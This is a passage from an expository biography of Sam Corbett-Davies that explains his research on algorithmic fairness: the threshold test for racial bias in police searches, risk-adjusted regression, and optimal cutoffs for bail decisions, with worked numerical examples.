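# Sam Corbett-Davies: career and research from Stanford to Meta

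## Education and career from Canterbury to Meta

Sam Corbett-Davies is a New Zealand-trained engineer and computer scientist who studies how to detect discrimination statistically from records of decisions made by people or programs. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford University in 2018 and then joined Facebook, now called Meta. He did his best-known work in the second half of his time at Stanford, when he and Sharad Goel, a professor there, wrote about police searches, bail, and the software that courts use to predict what defendants will do.

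That work belongs to algorithmic fairness, a field that grew quickly in the late 2010s. Courts, banks and hospitals were adopting statistical risk assessments, and journalists and academics worried that the models had learned human prejudice from the data. Researchers responded by defining fairness as mathematical conditions that a decision procedure either meets or fails. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that the three most prominent kinds of definition all have serious statistical flaws. They thought it often better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people of similar risk alike. Much of what is distinctive in Corbett-Davies's work comes from applying to algorithms the lessons of an older literature in economics and law on bias in human decisions.

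### Canterbury

Corbett-Davies studied mechatronics, the mix of mechanical engineering, electronics and software used in robots, at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch. The main source for these years is *Canterbury graduate at Stanford University* (2014), an item on the New Zealand news site Scoop. It reads like a university press release, but its facts are specific enough to be useful. He was one of three students in a mechatronics class of 21 who won Fulbright scholarships in 2013, and he also held a JR Templin Trust Scholarship. Geoff Chase, the professor who supervised him, rated him among the top mechatronics scholars of the previous ten years.

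He was already publishing, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists three conference papers from 2012 and one from 2013, all with him as first author. One describes an expert system (a program built around a specialist's rules) for pruning vines automatically. The other three concern augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world. In one, he and two co-authors used the Kinect, Microsoft's depth-sensing camera, to let people interact physically with virtual objects on a tabletop. The remaining two applied augmented reality to exposure therapy, in which patients confront what they fear under controlled conditions.

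"A Robot System for Pruning Grape Vines" appeared in the *Journal of Field Robotics* in 2017, with Corbett-Davies as the last of nine authors. By then he had been at Stanford for years and had moved on from the vine project to writing about courts.

### Stanford and the change of subject

He probably arrived at Stanford in the autumn of 2013. He told Scoop that Stanford alumni had won two Nobel prizes in his first month there, and the Nobel announcements come in October.

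His first thesis plan was a robotics system that would continuously watch YouTube videos and learn about millions of objects from how people used them. He reasoned that no manufacturer could ship a household robot that already knew every object it would meet, so the robot would have to learn new ones, and that demonstration was a natural way for its owner to teach it. By June 2014, Scoop reported, he had taken a course from Andrew Ng, who started Google Brain, and had attended some research meetings held by Sebastian Thrun, the engineer behind Google's self-driving car. He expected to stay five or six years and complete about four projects, which he would tie together in a thesis, and he thought he might return to Canterbury to lecture.

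"Enriching object detection with 2D-3D registration and continuous viewpoint estimation" fits that early direction. Christopher Choy, Michael Stark, Corbett-Davies and Silvio Savarese, a Stanford vision researcher, published it at CVPR 2015, a leading computer vision conference. Ordinary object detection draws a box around an object, such as a chair, in a photograph. The title describes the more ambitious task of aligning the image with a three-dimensional model and working out the camera's viewing angle. A robot needs that information to pick up the chair.

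Corbett-Davies then switched from computer vision to the study of bias and discrimination. dblp lists nothing under his name for 2016, and his next dated work appeared in the *Washington Post* on 17 October of that year. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) analyses COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. Two technical papers on discrimination followed in January and February 2017. He therefore changed subject between the 2015 vision paper and the autumn of 2016, probably some way before the end of that period, since the analysis must have taken time.

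Corbett-Davies is not known to have explained why he made it. The news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS in May 2016, and Goel was already working on stop-and-frisk policing, but the timing alone can't establish that either influenced him.

### The collaborators

Sharad Goel co-wrote every paper on discrimination that Corbett-Davies published as a student, and the two kept writing together after Corbett-Davies left for industry. Goel was an assistant professor in Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering, with courtesy appointments in sociology and computer science, and ran the Stanford Computational Policy Lab. His Stanford profile describes his field as computational social science, which applies large datasets and modern statistics to social questions, and lists policing, tests for racial bias, voter fraud and online privacy among his topics.

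Emma Pierson, a fellow doctoral student in computer science, co-wrote the *Post* article with Corbett-Davies, Goel and Avi Feller, an assistant professor at Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy. "Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination", a paper on making a test for police bias quicker to compute, lists Pierson first, with Corbett-Davies and Goel as co-authors. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, joined the four *Post* authors for "Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness" (2017), the technical paper on bail decisions, which lists Corbett-Davies first.

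Camelia Simoiu, who was also in Goel's department at Stanford, worked with Corbett-Davies and Goel on the 2017 paper that introduced the threshold test, a method for inferring how much evidence police require before they search drivers of different races. The paper is one of the main results of Corbett-Davies's career, but it appeared in a statistics journal and is missing from dblp, a computer science bibliography. Ravi Shroff, an applied statistician at New York University, worked on the other test in the thesis. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2019), by Jung, Corbett-Davies, Shroff and Goel, sets out that method. Shroff was also one of three people who joined Corbett-Davies and Goel for the 2023 journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

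The group is mixed for a computer science doctorate, spanning policy, law, statistics and management science, with only one other computer science student.

### The thesis

Stanford's catalogue entry for the thesis, Corbett-Davies (2018), in *Identifying bias in human and machine decisions*, settles the formal details. He submitted it to the Computer Science Department. Goel and Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist who studies human-computer interaction, were the degree supervisors. Dan Jurafsky, a computational linguist, was the committee member. (All three also appear in the entry as "thesis advisor", so a reader who looks only at that line would count one supervisor too many.)

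The thesis has two parts. In the first, Corbett-Davies explains the flaws in popular statistical tests for discrimination by people and proposes two replacements, the threshold test and risk-adjusted regression. The latter is used to test whether legitimate policy goals justify differences in how groups are treated. The central claim of the second part is that many early attempts to detect bias in algorithms have the same statistical limitations as the tests for bias in humans. This part ends with a framework for designing fair algorithmic decisions.

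That claim connects the two parts of the thesis. Researchers may compare how often searches of black and white drivers turn up drugs, or an algorithm's error rates for black and white defendants. Both comparisons average over people in very different situations, and the averages can mislead in the same way. All the data come from the US criminal justice system, although Corbett-Davies presented the methods as useful in any domain. In 2014 he had predicted that he would combine several projects into a thesis within five or six years, and he did so in about five, though on a different topic.

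The same year, he and Goel taught tutorials on fairness at two conferences, one on economics and computation and one on machine learning. The abstract for the second, ICML's *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, already contains the argument that nearly all the prominent definitions of fairness have shortcomings that can do harm when designers adopt them as objectives. They developed the tutorial material into the August 2018 paper.

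### The move to Facebook

The date of Corbett-Davies's move from Stanford to Meta has to be inferred from his listed affiliations. He was still at Stanford on 28 November 2018, when the byline of Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform*, described him as a researcher at the Stanford Computational Policy Lab. Stanford is also his affiliation in the 2019 committee lists of ACM FAccT, the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness (called FAT\* until 2020). He reviewed papers for the conference that year and sat on the three-person committee for its best interdisciplinary technical paper. The draft by Jung and colleagues dated 30 August 2019 also lists him at Stanford, but this is weaker evidence because academics often keep the affiliation under which they did the work.

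ACM FAT\*'s committee lists for its 2020 conference give him different affiliations, Facebook on the programme committee and Stanford on the tutorials committee. The conference met in January 2020, the same month as *Your Guide to BKC @ ACM FAT\* 2020* (2020), a guide to its sessions from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, but neither committee list is dated. An out-of-date profile could explain the Stanford entry, or a later update the Facebook one. He most likely moved during 2019, since organisers recruit reviewers months ahead, but the dated documents only place the move between the end of November 2018 and March 2021.

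Corbett-Davies was certainly at Facebook by March 2021. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at the company checks its running systems for unfairness, and lists all sixteen authors, including Corbett-Davies, under Facebook's name. On 11 March he and Miranda Bogen published a summary on the company's research site (Facebook, 2021), which gives his title as Research Science Manager, the only dated job title from his time at the company.

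He kept publishing, mostly with colleagues and on problems relevant to the company. dblp lists papers from 2021 and 2022 with Virginie Do, Jamal Atif and Nicolas Usunier on fairness in rankings and recommendations, and a 2022 paper on collecting more equitable training data, again with Goel as a co-author. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023) lists his affiliation in June 2023 as Meta Responsible AI.

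The last confirmed record of Corbett-Davies at Meta is the byline of *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024), from August 2024. The paper studies how to change the cutoff in a decision rule while keeping the risk of making things worse below a chosen level, and is not about fairness between groups. The byline places him in Menlo Park, California, but gives no team or title, so it is unclear whether he was still a manager or still worked on responsible AI. No record of his employer in 2025 or 2026 has been found, and his present position is unknown.

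### Five terms and forty defendants

Nearly all of the research from 2016 onwards relies on the same few concepts, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose a judge must decide what to do with 40 defendants awaiting trial, 20 from group A and 20 from group B, and wants to avoid missed court dates. Missed court dates are a convenient outcome because courts observe them directly, whereas rearrests depend partly on whom the police watch, as Corbett-Davies and Goel pointed out. Suppose also that we know what each defendant would do if released, which no real judge could know.

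A risk score estimates the probability that a person will do a particular thing. Corbett-Davies and Goel write *r(x)* for the true risk of a person with visible characteristics *x*, which is the share of people with those characteristics for whom the outcome occurs, and *s(x)* for the score that approximates it. Real tools often report a number from 1 to 10, but in this example each defendant gets a score of either 20% or 60%.

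| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants scored 20% | 5 (1 would miss court) | 15 (3 would miss court) |
| Defendants scored 60% | 15 (9 would miss court) | 5 (3 would miss court) |
| Base rate | 10 of 20, or 50% | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Would attend court | 10 | 14 |
| Would attend, but the rule detains them | 6 | 2 |
| False positive rate | 6 of 10, or 60% | 2 of 14, or 14% |

The base rate is the share of people in a group for whom the outcome occurs, regardless of their scores. It is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

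A threshold rule takes an action whenever a score passes a fixed cutoff *t*. With a cutoff of 50%, the judge detains the 15 high scorers in group A and the 5 in group B. The rule itself does not use group membership.

Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The scores here are calibrated because, in both groups, one in five defendants scored 20% would miss court, as would three in five of those scored 60%. If only one of group B's five high scorers were going to miss court, the scores would be miscalibrated, because a score of 60% would be accurate for group A but three times the actual risk for group B.

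The false positive rate covers a different set of people, the defendants who would have come to court. It is the share of them that the rule detains, which is 6 out of 10 in group A and 2 out of 14 in group B.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of detained people who would have come to court, which is 40% in both groups (6 out of 15 in group A and 2 out of 5 in group B). A detained defendant is therefore equally likely to have been detained needlessly in either group, but a defendant who would have come to court is about four times as likely to be detained in group A as in group B. The same cutoff and calibrated score apply to all 40 people. The false positive rates differ because more of group A scores 60%, and two in five people with that score would have come to court.

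## Testing police searches for racial bias

In the example of the forty defendants, we set the judge's cutoff ourselves. Police records show whom officers searched and what they found, but not how much suspicion an officer needed before searching, so a researcher has to infer that threshold. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors set out to detect whether officers hold racial groups to different standards, for example by searching black drivers at a 5% chance of finding contraband but waiting for 15% with white drivers.

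Between 2009 and 2014, officers in North Carolina's largest local police departments searched 5.4% of the black drivers they stopped and 3.1% of the white drivers. Bias could explain the gap, but so could a difference in how often drivers in each group gave officers good reason to search. Analysts can adjust for recorded factors, but officers also react to nervousness and evasive answers, which are hard to record.

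The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which gets around this problem because the analyst doesn't need to know what the officer saw. The test compares how often searches succeed (the hit rate) instead of how often they happen. An officer who searches black drivers on weaker evidence should find nothing more often, so a lower hit rate for black drivers suggests a lower standard for searching them.

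### How a fair cutoff can look biased

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses a simple example to show that the outcome test can still give the wrong answer. Low-risk drivers of both races carry contraband 1% of the time. High-risk drivers carry it 75% of the time if they are white and 50% if they are black, and officers can easily tell high-risk drivers from low-risk ones. Suppose there are 100 high-risk drivers of each race, and officers search everyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying contraband. They search all the high-risk drivers and find contraband on 75 white drivers and 50 black drivers. The hit rates of 75% and 50% look like bias against black drivers, although officers applied the same cutoff to both races.

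Only drivers close to the cutoff, at 9% or 11%, could reveal it, and this example has none. The hit rate averages over people far above the cutoff, so it depends on how risky they are. This is called the problem of infra-marginality.

Comparing hit rates can also hide real bias. Suppose the officers search another 50 white drivers from the low-risk group for no good reason. At a 1% risk each, these searches would find contraband on an average of 0.5 drivers, so the white hit rate would fall to 75.5 out of 150, or about 50%. The hit rates would then match, even though officers were searching white drivers at 1% risk but not black drivers at the same risk.

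Considering search rates and hit rates together helps, but it can still mislead about bias. In another of the paper's examples, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Both comparisons point to bias against red drivers. The four figures are consistent with search cutoffs of 30% for red and 35% for blue, which would mean bias against red drivers. But they are also consistent with cutoffs of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which would mean bias against blue drivers. In the second case, the blue drivers' risks are more spread out, so officers can more easily tell who is carrying something.

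### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimate the cutoff and the spread of risk together. Their threshold test needs four facts about each stop: the driver's race, the officer's department, whether the officer searched, and whether the search found contraband. The model assumes that an officer combines everything visible into one probability, *p*, that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if *p* reaches a cutoff *t*, and the search finds contraband with probability *p*. The data don't have to include nervousness, because *p* already accounts for it.

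For each race in each department, the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with one parameter for its mean and another for how tightly the values bunch together. The observed rates then correspond to two features of the curve:

- search rate = Pr(*p* ≥ *t*), the area to the right of the cutoff
- hit rate = E[*p* | *p* ≥ *t*], the average risk within that area

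This leaves three unknowns (mean, bunching and cutoff) for every two observed rates, or 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates across four racial groups and 100 departments. The researchers cut the unknowns to 606 by assuming that race and department contribute separately to the shape of the curve. For example, if the odds that a stopped driver has contraband are one and a half times as high for one race as for another in Raleigh, the same ratio must hold in every other department. The cutoffs can still differ for every race in every department, though the model pulls estimates based on few stops towards the average.

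The North Carolina data covered 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local departments.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Hit rates for white and black drivers differed by only three percentage points, but the search cutoff inferred with the threshold test was about twice as high for white drivers. The inferred cutoff was lower for black drivers in nearly every department. In 42 of the 100 departments, search rates and hit rates led to conflicting conclusions about bias against black drivers.

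Raleigh is the paper's main real-world case of infra-marginality. Police there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The lower success rate for white drivers suggested bias against them under the outcome test. The threshold test suggested the opposite, estimating that officers searched black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. It reached this result by inferring that a small group of black drivers was very likely to have contraband. Corbett-Davies and his coauthors preferred this reading partly because it agreed with earlier research, which is weak support for a new test. Stronger evidence is that black drivers stopped in Raleigh were three times as likely as white drivers to be searched because an officer had seen suspected contraband. Such searches succeed 52%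 of the time, so they would produce the high-risk group that the test inferred.

To check whether the result depended on treating all searches alike, Corbett-Davies and his co-authors also ran the test on only searches based on probable cause, a stricter legal standard, and excluded those probably triggered by a driver's probation status. The cutoffs became 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. The gap remained, but the white cutoff had more than doubled, so I trust the ordering of the groups much more than the levels. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, they found little "discrimination", as they should if the test works. The records did not include the offence an officer suspected. If officers search more readily for cocaine than for marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often in some groups, the test could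 misclassify that policy as bias.

The test also defines bias narrowly. An officer who wrongly treats race as evidence of guilt still passes if they apply the same cutoff to the resulting probabilities for every race. US law generally forbids officers to treat race as evidence of guilt, even when doing so improves their predictions.

The most serious objection is that the model's assumptions do part of the work. Corbett-Davies accepted this as a co-author of the 2019 draft by Jung and colleagues, which describes the test as depending partly on its prior assumptions and structure, and as hard for non-specialists to use. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, repeated the criticism and offered a simpler alternative. Their robust outcome test reports bias only when officers search a group more often and those searches succeed less often. The answer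 is guaranteed to be right if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises, or only falls, as risk increases. (The red and blue example breaks this condition, because the blue group is overrepresented at both extremes.)

The simpler rule still points to bias against black and Hispanic drivers when applied to the North Carolina totals. It would be inconclusive about black drivers in Raleigh, so the paper's most distinctive result is also the one that depends most on the model. In California, Gaebler and Goel found evidence of bias against black people in 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other cases were inconclusive.

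More recently, Yuan (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found that fitting the test separately to stops in daylight and darkness lets the risk distributions drift and the cutoffs fluctuate arbitrarily. Yuan's version fits both sets of stops together and holds the distributions fixed. Simoiu and colleagues had refitted the model to different times of day in their original robustness checks, so the criticism is relevant to those checks, although the racial gap remained each time.

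### Making the test faster

The original test was slow because it had to compute areas and averages under beta curves repeatedly. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) replaced those curves with what they called discriminant distributions. Their model assumes that people with and without weapons give off signals of suspicion, and that the signals in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. An officer sees a person's signal and estimates the chance that the person has a weapon.

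Two numbers determine the resulting spread of risk: φ, the share of people carrying weapons, and δ, the distance between the centres of the bell curves in standard deviations. Every cutoff on risk corresponds to a cutoff *x* on the signal. If *T(x)* is the area of a standard bell curve to the right of *x*, then:

search rate = (1 − φ)*T(x)* + φ*T(x − δ)*

The hit rate is the second term divided by the whole sum. Computers can very quickly evaluate these expressions and work out how they change.

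Analysing frisks (pat-downs for weapons) across 2.7 million stops of pedestrians in New York took 42 seconds instead of 5,977, a 143-fold speedup. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues fitted the model nearly 100 times for the paper, which took less than a day instead of about two months. The new cutoffs had a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones and were again lower for black and Hispanic people. This is some evidence that the choice of curve isn't driving the result, though both versions assume that race and location contribute separately.

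### Ninety-five million stops

The faster test made a national analysis practical. Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues (2017) released their first results in a working paper, *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final study in 2020. Corbett-Davies was fourth of the eleven authors on the final study. They requested records from all 50 state patrols and more than 100 city police departments. They collected 255 million records and analysed about 95 million stops made from 2011 to 2018 by 21 state patrols and 35 city departments.

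To study who got stopped, Corbett-Davies and his colleagues used the "veil of darkness" test, which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway introduced in 2006. Officers find it harder to see a driver's race after dark. Since the sun sets at different times through the year, analysts can compare 7 pm stops in daylight with 7 pm stops in darkness. In Texas, according to NYU's *Black drivers more likely to be stopped by police*, about 25% of drivers stopped just before sunset were black, against about 20% just after dusk. The national estimate was smaller. Near the spring and autumn clock changes, the odds that a stopped driver was black were 3% to 4% lower in darkness, after adjustment for time and place. Street lighting could make this an underestimate of bias, while differences in how people drive after dark could make it too high or too low.

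For searches, the team had enough detail from eight state patrols and six cities.

| | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| State patrols: white | 1.9% | 32.0% | 20.9% |
| State patrols: black | 4.3% | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| State patrols: Hispanic | 4.1% | 24.3% | 13.9% |
| Cities: white | 3.9% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| Cities: black | 9.5% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Cities: Hispanic | 7.2% | 11.0% | 4.6% |

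Black and Hispanic drivers had higher search rates and lower hit rates than white drivers in both sets of agencies, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the threshold test alone. To check whether their prior assumptions mattered, the researchers made them half as wide and then half as wide again, and got nearly identical results. They could not rule out differences in policy within a county or police district.

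They also looked at Colorado and Washington, which legalised recreational marijuana at the end of 2012. Searches of white, black and Hispanic drivers fell substantially, with no similar drop in 12 states that had not legalised it. Fruitless searches fell by about a third in the following year. Police still applied a higher cutoff for searching white drivers than for searching black and Hispanic drivers.

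### Disparities that risk does not justify

A rule that applies to everyone can still burden one group for no good reason. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that the requirement was unlawful, whatever the company had intended, because the diploma had little to do with doing the job. Lawyers call such an unjustified burden disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which involves a discriminatory purpose.

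Racial bias in police searches is difficult to measure with an ordinary regression. Suppose officers record 60% of black pedestrians and 40% of white pedestrians as making "furtive movements", and frisk everyone they record this way. Suppose also that these movements have no connection with carrying a weapon. The frisk rates differ by 20 points, but the gap vanishes if an analyst controls for furtive movements, because officers frisk black and white pedestrians with the same entry on the form at the same rate. The analyst has treated a useless criterion as a justification for the disparity it caused. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias.

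Adjusting for too little is also a mistake. If a suspicious bulge predicts a weapon and is more common in one group, leaving it out of the analysis makes a sensible reason for frisking look like discrimination.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) address both problems with risk-adjusted regression in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*. They use all the recorded information to estimate each person's risk, then compare decisions for people of different races with the same estimated risk. Furtive movements therefore count only to the extent that they predict weapons. They also calculate how much the answer could change if the risk estimates were wrong. The paper had earlier circulated as *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, and its 2026 byline still lists Corbett-Davies under Stanford, as the 2019 draft did.

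They applied this to 2.2 million New York pedestrian stops from 2008 to 2011. They trained a model on frisks from the first two years, where they knew whether officers had found a weapon, and used it to estimate the risk that each person stopped in the last two years had one. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians, a gap of 13 to 14 points. Controlling for everything on the stop form cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. Controlling for estimated risk alone raised it to about 15, because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to have a weapon but less likely to be frisked.

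The 2019 draft by Jung and colleagues includes a useful check on artificial data. In these data, race played no direct part in frisk decisions, but black people had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked at the same risk. The regression with every control found almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression came close to the true figure. This was a fairly easy test, since the recorded variables captured almost everything that mattered.

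Officers see things they don't record on the form, and nobody knows whether the people they didn't frisk had weapons. To estimate how much this missing information could distort the risk estimates, the researchers deleted 20 variables describing the circumstances of each stop and measured how far the estimates moved. Errors of that size could reduce the disparity to 7.5 points, half the original estimate, but no lower. Another objection is that police might have good reasons to frisk lower-risk people in some neighbourhoods. In the draft, controlling for precinct and type of location reduced the odds ratio for Hispanic people from 1.9 to 1.6 and left it at about 2.0 for black people.

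Gaebler and Goel consider the method effective but limited by its need for detailed data. It also requires an outcome that people can define and measure. Weapon searches have such an outcome, but college admissions may not, because decision makers care about several things at once.

### People the police never stopped

Records of searches and frisks include only people whom the police had already stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argued that this can badly distort estimates of bias in how police treat people after the stop. If officers stop white people only when they look especially suspicious, the white people in the records will pose a greater threat, on average, than the black people. Equal treatment after the stop may then conceal discrimination, and adding control variables often can't fix the problem.

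Knox, Lowe and Mummolo estimated that 39% of uses of force against black and Hispanic people in the New York data were discriminatory, compared with 10% in an analysis that ignored bias in stops. In *Corrigendum*, they later revisited how severe they had assumed that bias to be in one table of force estimates, so the finding that accounting for it raises the estimate is more reliable than the exact size of the increase.

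The frisk data fit this account. In a 2019 draft, Jung and colleagues estimated the chance of carrying a weapon at 2.7% for stopped white pedestrians, 1.5% for black pedestrians and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. Risk adjustment partly addresses the problem by comparing people of similar risk, and the threshold test allows each group to have its own risk distribution. Both can therefore still help show how officers treat people after stopping them. Neither accounts for the harm of an unjustified stop, and selective stopping could also produce risk distributions that the threshold test doesn't allow.

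Pierson and colleagues had already offered a partial answer by extending the fast test to stops themselves. They used census data to estimate whom officers would encounter in each precinct, and analysed about 723,000 stops for suspected weapon possession. Residents are an imperfect stand-in for people on the street, so they also tried halving and doubling the white share of the population. The inferred cutoff for a stop stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white people and between 0.8% and 1.2% for black people.

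The veil-of-darkness test is another partial answer, and Knox and colleagues accept that it greatly reduces the problem if its assumptions hold. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) used differences in how readily individual officers make arrests to infer who is missing from the records in Chicago and Seattle. They estimated that black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of the wider group at risk of arrest.

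## Choosing a fair rule for bail and other risk-based decisions

A bail algorithm's cutoff is visible, unlike the one police use when deciding whom to search. The hard part is deciding where to set it and whether it should be the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies started working on that problem during a public argument about COMPAS.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. In one of their examples, COMPAS rated a black defendant who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter as high risk, and a white defendant as low risk. Two years later, ProPublica reported, the black defendant had no new charges, while the white defendant was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

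The statistical case was based on records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classified 42% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 22% of white defendants. The tool's developers replied that false positive rates were the wrong measure. They thought a risk label should mean the same thing for everyone, and by that standard COMPAS did well. About 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants who scored 7 out of 10 were later rearrested.

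In October 2016, Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in the *Washington Post* that the charge of bias was "actually not that clear". They also raised the possibility of ending bail requirements. Corbett-Davies has made no known public statement about catastrophic AI risk or alignment.

Both sides' numbers were correct. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that, outside a few degenerate cases, a risk score cannot be calibrated and also have equal averages across groups, both among people who would reoffend and among those who would not. Many researchers saw this as a tragic choice between two good things. Corbett-Davies and Goel thought it mostly showed that several flawed definitions of fairness conflict with one another.

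### Why a single cutoff does the most good

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) starts from what a court is trying to achieve. Detaining people prevents some violent crime, but it also has social and financial costs. The paper combines the two in one quantity, the average over all defendants of:

*d(x)* × (*r(x)* − *c*)

Here *d(x)* is 1 if the rule detains a person with characteristics *x* and 0 if it releases them, and *r(x)* is that person's risk of committing a violent crime. The constant *c* is the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, *c* is 0.5.

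Detaining someone with a 60% risk then adds 0.1 to the total, while detaining someone with a 20% risk subtracts 0.3. The total is highest if the court detains everyone whose risk is above *c* and nobody whose risk is below it. Race doesn't appear in the formula, so the best cutoff is the same for every group.

Suppose group A has 100 people with a 60% risk of reoffending and 100 with a 20% risk, while group B has 50 people at 60% and 150 at 20%. With a cutoff of 50%, the court detains 100 people in A, of whom 40 would not have reoffended. Another 80 people in A who would not reoffend go free, so the false positive rate is 40 out of 120, or 33%. In B, the rate is 20 out of 140, or 14%.

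The court can equalise these rates by detaining about 33 more low-risk people in B, or by releasing about 57 high-risk people in A, of whom about 34 would reoffend.

| | Single cutoff | Detain more of B | Release more of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People detained | 150 | 183 | 93 |
| Released people who reoffend | 50 | 43 | 84 |
| False positive rate, A and B | 33% and 14% | 33% and 33% | 14% and 14% |
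| Net benefit, in crimes prevented | 15 | 5 | 9 |

Releasing people from A has the smaller downside of the two options, because it also avoids 57 detentions. But everyone in B with a 60% risk stays in jail, while more than half of the people in A with the same risk are released.

Real risk scores take many values, so a court can usually equalise rates by moving the cutoffs instead of choosing among people with identical scores. The 2017 paper proves that the best way to do this is to set a separate cutoff for each group. To equalise detention rates at 30%, for example, the court should detain the riskiest 30% of each group, which puts the cutoff at a different risk level in each.

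The argument is harder for equal false positive rates. Suppose a rule detains ten people at 20% risk while leaving twenty people at 60% risk free. Eight of the ten would not have reoffended, and neither would eight of the twenty. Detaining the twenty and freeing the ten would leave the false positive rate unchanged but prevent twelve crimes instead of two. The court can keep making such swaps until each group has a single risk cutoff. Other researchers had already proposed rules of this kind but had not proved them optimal.

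Separate cutoffs for each race also create a legal problem in the United States. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard, to a rule that released a black defendant and detained an equally risky white one.

### The cost in Broward County

To estimate the effects of these constraints, the researchers took records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County and built their own risk model without using race. They required every rule to detain 30% of defendants, the same share that COMPAS classed as medium or high risk. They then compared each constrained rule with a single cutoff.

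| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cutoff, however, detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

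"Violent crime" in these estimates means an arrest for violent crime within two years. The most serious practical objection is that police may catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another. Suppose they catch everyone in group A who reoffends, but only two-thirds of those in group B. People in B with a true risk of 60% will then appear to have a risk of 40%, and a judge with a 50% cutoff will release them all. In terms of true risk, the judge's cutoff is 50% for A and 75% for B. Checking calibration wouldn't expose the problem, because the check relies on the same arrests.

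Corbett-Davies and Goel called this label bias, and considered it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They partly addressed it by predicting violent crime instead of drug offences, because police arrest black drug offenders more readily than white ones. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp found that the racial mix of people arrested for violence matched both victims' and offenders' own reports. Their finding supports this approach, but doesn't directly test the Broward arrests. The COMPAS calibration figures are more vulnerable to label bias than the cost estimates, because the calibration figures count arrests for any crime.

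The choice of objective matters just as much. The single cutoff follows from simple algebra once *c* is assumed to be the same for everyone, so anyone who rejects the cutoff has reason to question that assumption. Jailing a parent who is the sole carer for her children plausibly does more harm than jailing someone without children. Corbett-Davies and Goel also cited work by Huq, their co-author on the 2017 paper, to suggest that detaining black defendants may have a higher social cost. If so, the cutoff for black defendants would be higher under their framework. They wanted policymakers to argue for such a difference openly, rather than arrive at one by equalising error rates. The formula also leaves out long-term effects, as the 2017 paper acknowledges.

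### How much error rates should matter

Someone in group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be in jail as a similarly harmless person in group B. It seems reasonable for that person to complain, even after learning that the court used the same cutoff for everybody.

Corbett-Davies and Goel replied that false positive rates can change for reasons unrelated to how well a court treats people. Suppose police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences, and bring in 200 more people with a 20% risk of reoffending. The court releases all of them. Group A now has 280 people who would not reoffend. The court still detains 40 of them, so the extra arrests have lowered A's false positive rate to 14%, the same as B's.

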